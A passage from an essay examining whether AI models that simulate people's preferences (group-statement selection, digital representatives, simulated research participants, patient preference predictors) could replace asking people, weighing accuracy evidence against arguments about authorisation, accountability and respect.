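If the model's predictions are perfect and it always finds the best statement, this method guarantees a form of proportional representation. Whenever 20 people would all rate some other statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them must already have a statement they rate that highly. So a cohesive fifth of the population can't be ignored completely, even if everyone else dislikes its position.

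To test the model's accuracy, Fish and colleagues hid one of each person's five ratings at a time and had the model predict it. The average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was right 83.3% of the time when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was doing more than identifying popular statements.

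The team then showed the final list to 100 new people and assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four of them said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The number was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in one step, without the voting procedure. The original participants never rated the final statements, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the model's predictions about those statements were.

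For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a final vote to verify the proposed list. Participants would rate the list alongside statements written by other participants. If one of those statements revealed a large group that the list did not represent, the organisers would reject the list. The model's errors could then waste time, but they would be less likely to determine the outcome unnoticed.

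### Digital representatives

These systems still require people to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators reduce the work of mediating but not of participating, and that participants' attention limits how much deliberation is possible. Digital representatives could save participants some of that work.

Jarrett and colleagues trained models on discussions from the Habermas Machine project, which had 2,290 participants. Each model read a person's opinion and a draft group statement, then wrote a prediction of that person's critique. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. A small trained model only predicted agreement with the draft, while a larger one also included the warning.

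Jarrett and colleagues count a representative as good if the group's final statement is worth as much to the participants as it would have been with their real critiques, even if the representative doesn't reproduce anyone's exact words. They replaced one participant's critique, or everyone's, with critiques written by models, and had a separate model estimate how much the participants would agree with the resulting statement. Critiques from untrained models lowered the estimated agreement significantly, while critiques from trained models lowered it little or not at all.

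This test can miss some failures. In an AI judge's assessment, replacing one critique made little difference to the final statement, whichever model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A representative could therefore misstate an unusual person's objection and still do well on the test, because the real objection would have had little effect either.

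No participant confirmed that a simulated critique expressed their view, and none rated a statement based on one. Jarrett and colleagues call for such checks. They intend their representatives for testing decision procedures before real people use those procedures, and warn against using the representatives to replace human accountability in decisions.

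## If simulation were accurate, could it replace asking people?

Suppose a model made none of these errors and could predict how every shopkeeper, commuter and resident would rank the options for the shopping street, how strongly each felt, and what they would say at a public meeting. The city would not have to pay for a survey, and people would not have to spend an evening at the meeting. Whether anyone would lose something depends on what purpose asking people serves.

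### Deliberation inside one head

Political theorists argued about a version of this question before language models existed. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate only if it comes out of a discussion among the people it affects. A village can hold such a discussion, but a country of millions can't. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2003), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposes a way round the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

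1. A legitimate decision comes from free and equal deliberation among everyone it affects.
2. In a large society, those people can't all talk to one another.
3. The usual ways of shrinking the discussion fail.
4. Deliberation also has an internal side, in which each person weighs the reasons for and against a course of action.
5. So much of the work should move inside people's heads, where those who are absent can be "imaginatively present".

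*Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (Ralston, 2010) explains why Goodin rejects the usual remedies. A city could bring together a random sample of citizens, but nobody can guarantee that the whole population would have reached the same conclusion. Or everyone could speak in public while formal institutions decide, which in Goodin's view guarantees "everyone a voice but no one a hearing". Goodin suggests instead that each citizen imagine being in the place of other people they know of and ask, "What would they say about this proposal?"

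Iris Marion Young (1997), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, denied that people can trade places in this way. With the help of a summary by La Caze (2020), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, we can set out her argument like this:

1. Moral respect requires reciprocity, so each person has to take the other's point of view seriously.
2. People's life histories and social positions vary greatly, so their positions aren't interchangeable.
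3. Someone who imagines being in another person's place therefore doesn't come to understand that person's experience.
4. So respect requires listening to what people say about their own lives.

A perfect model would remove much of the worry in Young's third step, at least for a city that only needs to know what people want. It would not affect her claim about respect, because a resident might reasonably feel slighted if the city worked out her opinion correctly but never spoke to her.

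Goodin's argument doesn't justify that slight. He starts from the fact that millions of people can't all talk to one another, which is no reason not to ask the residents of one street. Ralston also reads him as recommending internal deliberation alongside public discussion, with neither replacing the other. And AI has made it easier to ask people as well as to imagine their views, as Park and colleagues showed with their AI interviewer.

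It also matters who does the deliberating. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. This is only one jury, but it supports Goodin's view that much of deliberation is private reflection. The jurors did that reflecting themselves, though. If a model does it for the city, the shopkeepers and residents learn nothing about each other's needs, such as deliveries and sleep.

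### What asking does besides inform

Even if you know for certain that your neighbour would lend you her bicycle, you don't have her permission until she says yes. In politics, the equivalent of this permission is *authorisation*.

Dryzek (2008) discusses the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Nobody elected him, and most of those people don't know who he is. Dryzek thinks the claim makes more sense if Bono represents a way of thinking about a problem instead of a population. A model could similarly present the city with the case against night-time noise without claiming to speak for the residents.

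A binding vote authorises a decision, even on behalf of those who voted against it, as long as they accept the vote as a fair way to settle the matter. A poll doesn't authorise a decision, because its respondents give their opinions without necessarily agreeing that anyone should act on them, and people outside the sample aren't asked. The raters who train a reward model authorise even less, since they can't know which questions it will later help to answer. A developer can therefore collect real preferences, combine them well, and still act without the authorisation of the people concerned.

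Asking also gives people a chance to object or change their minds. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes a British case from 2008. Hannah, aged 12, had heart failure, and her doctors thought she would probably die within months without a transplant. She refused it and said she wouldn't change her mind. She later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

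With a perfect predictor, the doctors might have known this at the start and operated at once. But Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being free to refuse may have given her room to reconsider, and that forced treatment might have hardened her opposition. The prediction that she would change her mind might have been true only if nobody acted on it. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe the standard view that competent adults have a "right to be wrong". On that view, doctors must respect a refusal even if they are certain the patient will regret it, so a more accurate prediction wouldn't entitle them to overrule it.

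Voters can change their minds until they cast their ballots, and again if there is another vote. They have less opportunity to object to the question itself, but someone who dislikes all three plans for the street can still campaign against holding the vote. In a poll, that person's answer may just be recorded as missing.

Finally, asking can give people *someone to hold to account*. If the spokesperson for a residents' association gets the residents' views wrong, they can demand an explanation and choose somebody else. They can't do that with a model, although they can blame the official who relied on it. They may need to do so even if the model predicts their views perfectly, because residents can want a plan that turns out badly for them.

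Polls don't solve this problem, since a pollster usually answers to whoever paid for the poll. Elections do better because councillors have to seek re-election. A referendum authorises a decision but can leave nobody accountable for it, because voters don't have to justify their ballots and officials can say they only carried out the result.

### Simulated research participants

Some researchers and companies already propose replacing people with models in surveys, experiments and product tests. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, including three commercial products. Ten were in favour with few or no reservations, five combined support with concern, and one was critical. The reasons given included speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six). One proposal estimated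 that a model's answers cost about a thirtieth as much as crowdworkers' answers.

Several of Agnew and colleagues' objections are about accuracy. Models make things up, for example, and a model trained before 2018 wouldn't have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy shifted that year. They accept that better models might overcome such problems, but argue that no technical progress would resolve other objections.

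One of these is about understanding. Agnew and colleagues think researchers have too little in common with a model to interpret its answers as they would a person's. When a participant clicks "2" on a seven-point scale, the researcher takes it as a preference, partly because the researcher can imagine doing the same in that person's position. The same click would mean little if an alien had nudged the mouse.

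This objection seems weaker if the simulation is accurate. If a model had matched real people on thousands of new questions, a researcher could rely on it without having to imagine being the model, as a doctor relies on a thermometer. The objection also fits awkwardly with Young's argument, because the objection depends on people being able to trade places. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that this ability varies, and that researchers in an unfamiliar culture have to keep questioning their assumptions.

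Their objection about power is stronger. Real participants can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study. If a model replaces them, the developer gains control that the participants had. A model might predict exactly which participants would walk out of a study, but the researcher would still decide whether to stop it.

Some of the proposals recommend simulating women, racial minorities or "vulnerable populations" to make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues reply that researchers have a long history of excluding and exploiting such groups. Simulating them makes a dataset look inclusive while the real people still have no say. Models also tend to portray some of these groups as outsiders see them, but the objection would apply even if the simulation were accurate. It is most convincing when what the research produces will affect the group.

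Some defenders of simulation want only limited use. Dillion and colleagues, whose proposal is included in the review, suggested using models for particular topics, tasks and stages of research. For example, a team could try out a questionnaire on a model and fix the confusing questions before giving it to people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that models can complement human participants but can't replace them.

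The argument that simulation spares people distress is harder for the critics to answer. Aher and colleagues give the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Nobody should test bad advice on people at risk, and Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that the current technical limits of models don't defeat this argument. But people at risk would then receive whatever advice worked on the model, so the model's mistakes would harm them even though nobody had experimented on them.

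Agnew and colleagues don't completely rule out replacing participants with models. They want participants to help set the agenda, supervise the models that stand in for them, and have a way to seek redress. Some communities may be happy to hand the work of taking part to models, but researchers would have to ask them first.

### Patients who can no longer speak

A patient in a coma can't answer questions, so someone else has to decide about treatment. In many countries, a relative or other *surrogate* makes the decision under the standard of *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The main alternative is to decide according to the patient's *best interests*.

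Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes by describing hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer. They ask which treatments these people would want and have the surrogates guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Most scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain the patient's life, such as a ventilator for someone in a coma after a stroke.

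Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Those whom the patient had chosen did no better than legally assigned relatives, and having discussed treatment beforehand made no significant difference. Asking helped the couples in Eyal and colleagues' study a great deal, but they discussed the exact statements on the test. A surrogate who has only heard the patient say "I don't want to be a burden" still doesn't know whether the patient would accept a ventilator for a week.

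Surrogates can score highly even when they know little about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. In one scenario, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always answering "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

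Surrogates' own preferences may be part of the problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partners' wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computed alternative, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then predict what an incapacitated patient would probably want. Critics objected that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, and that a prediction based on correlations across a population doesn't reflect them, even when it is correct.

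Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to train a language model on information about the individual, such as their writings and medical records. They reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). By then another team, which included two of those critics, had built a similar tool using other machine-learning methods. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%. This is promising, but we can't tell how much better the tool predicts than relatives do unless both answer the same questions. We would also need to know how often guessing the most popular answer would have been right.

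Nobody can check a prediction with the patient who needs it, because the patient may die or recover with different views. Earp and colleagues reply that the same is true of relatives' predictions, so researchers should compare the two methods on people who can still answer. Critics say that a model can't understand a patient's reasons, but Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether someone would refuse treatment in a long coma even if nobody knows why. A model could also point the family to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

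It is also unclear whether the predictor should predict what a patient would choose or what their deeper values favor. A patient who is terrified of needles might refuse an intravenous drug even though it would serve everything else they care about. Earp and colleagues say the tool should follow the patient's deeper values instead of the refusal. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide which of a patient's likely choices don't count, and the patient can't dispute that decision.

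*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Interviewees commonly thought that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that predictions might be biased against minorities. Earp and colleagues agree that families and doctors should remain responsible, though some critics worry that a family will find it hard to go against a computed answer.

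Ballantyne and Style suggest an approach that would reduce several of these problems. While a person is still well, the predictor could draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want, and the person could then correct and approve it. This would save them some work, and they would still authorise the result.

### Children, future people and animals

A young child has never had settled views, so there are no earlier wishes to reconstruct, as there are for an adult in a coma. Wilkinson and colleagues consider predicting the views of the adult the child will become. We could predict what that adult would choose if they could travel back in time, or whether they will be glad about the decision. These predictions may differ, because the treatment can change what the person values. Some choices make people more likely to approve of them later, and some decisions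 lead to regret whichever option people take. If a child dies after refusing treatment, there will be no future adult to approve or object.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that such predictions might help adults judge the best interests of children who will later be able to decide for themselves. They would give predicted preferences no formal role for children who will never be able to do so. Many children can already say what they want, and adults should take this into account even when the final decision has to be made by an adult.

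We can't yet ask future people what they want. As Philosophy News points out, they can't authorise those who claim to represent them or hold them to account, and their interests will conflict with one another. Their preferences may also depend on what we do. Someone may like a car-free street because they grew up on one, or a bus lane because they grew up with that. If so, an accurate prediction of future approval would support both plans. Officials who speak for future people can at least answer to a present-day parliament or court, which can examine their reasoning.

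Animals have interests but no opinions about things like bus lanes, so a model that writes a speech for a hedgehog isn't predicting a view that anybody holds. In a 1996 passage quoted in Lancaster University's teaching material, Goodin says it is impractical to give nature's interests their own vote, and relies instead on people to internalise those interests through democratic discussion. People can do this sincerely and still put their own convenience first. A city that wants to protect hedgehogs would do better to estimate how each plan would affect them, using evidence that others can check, such as road deaths.
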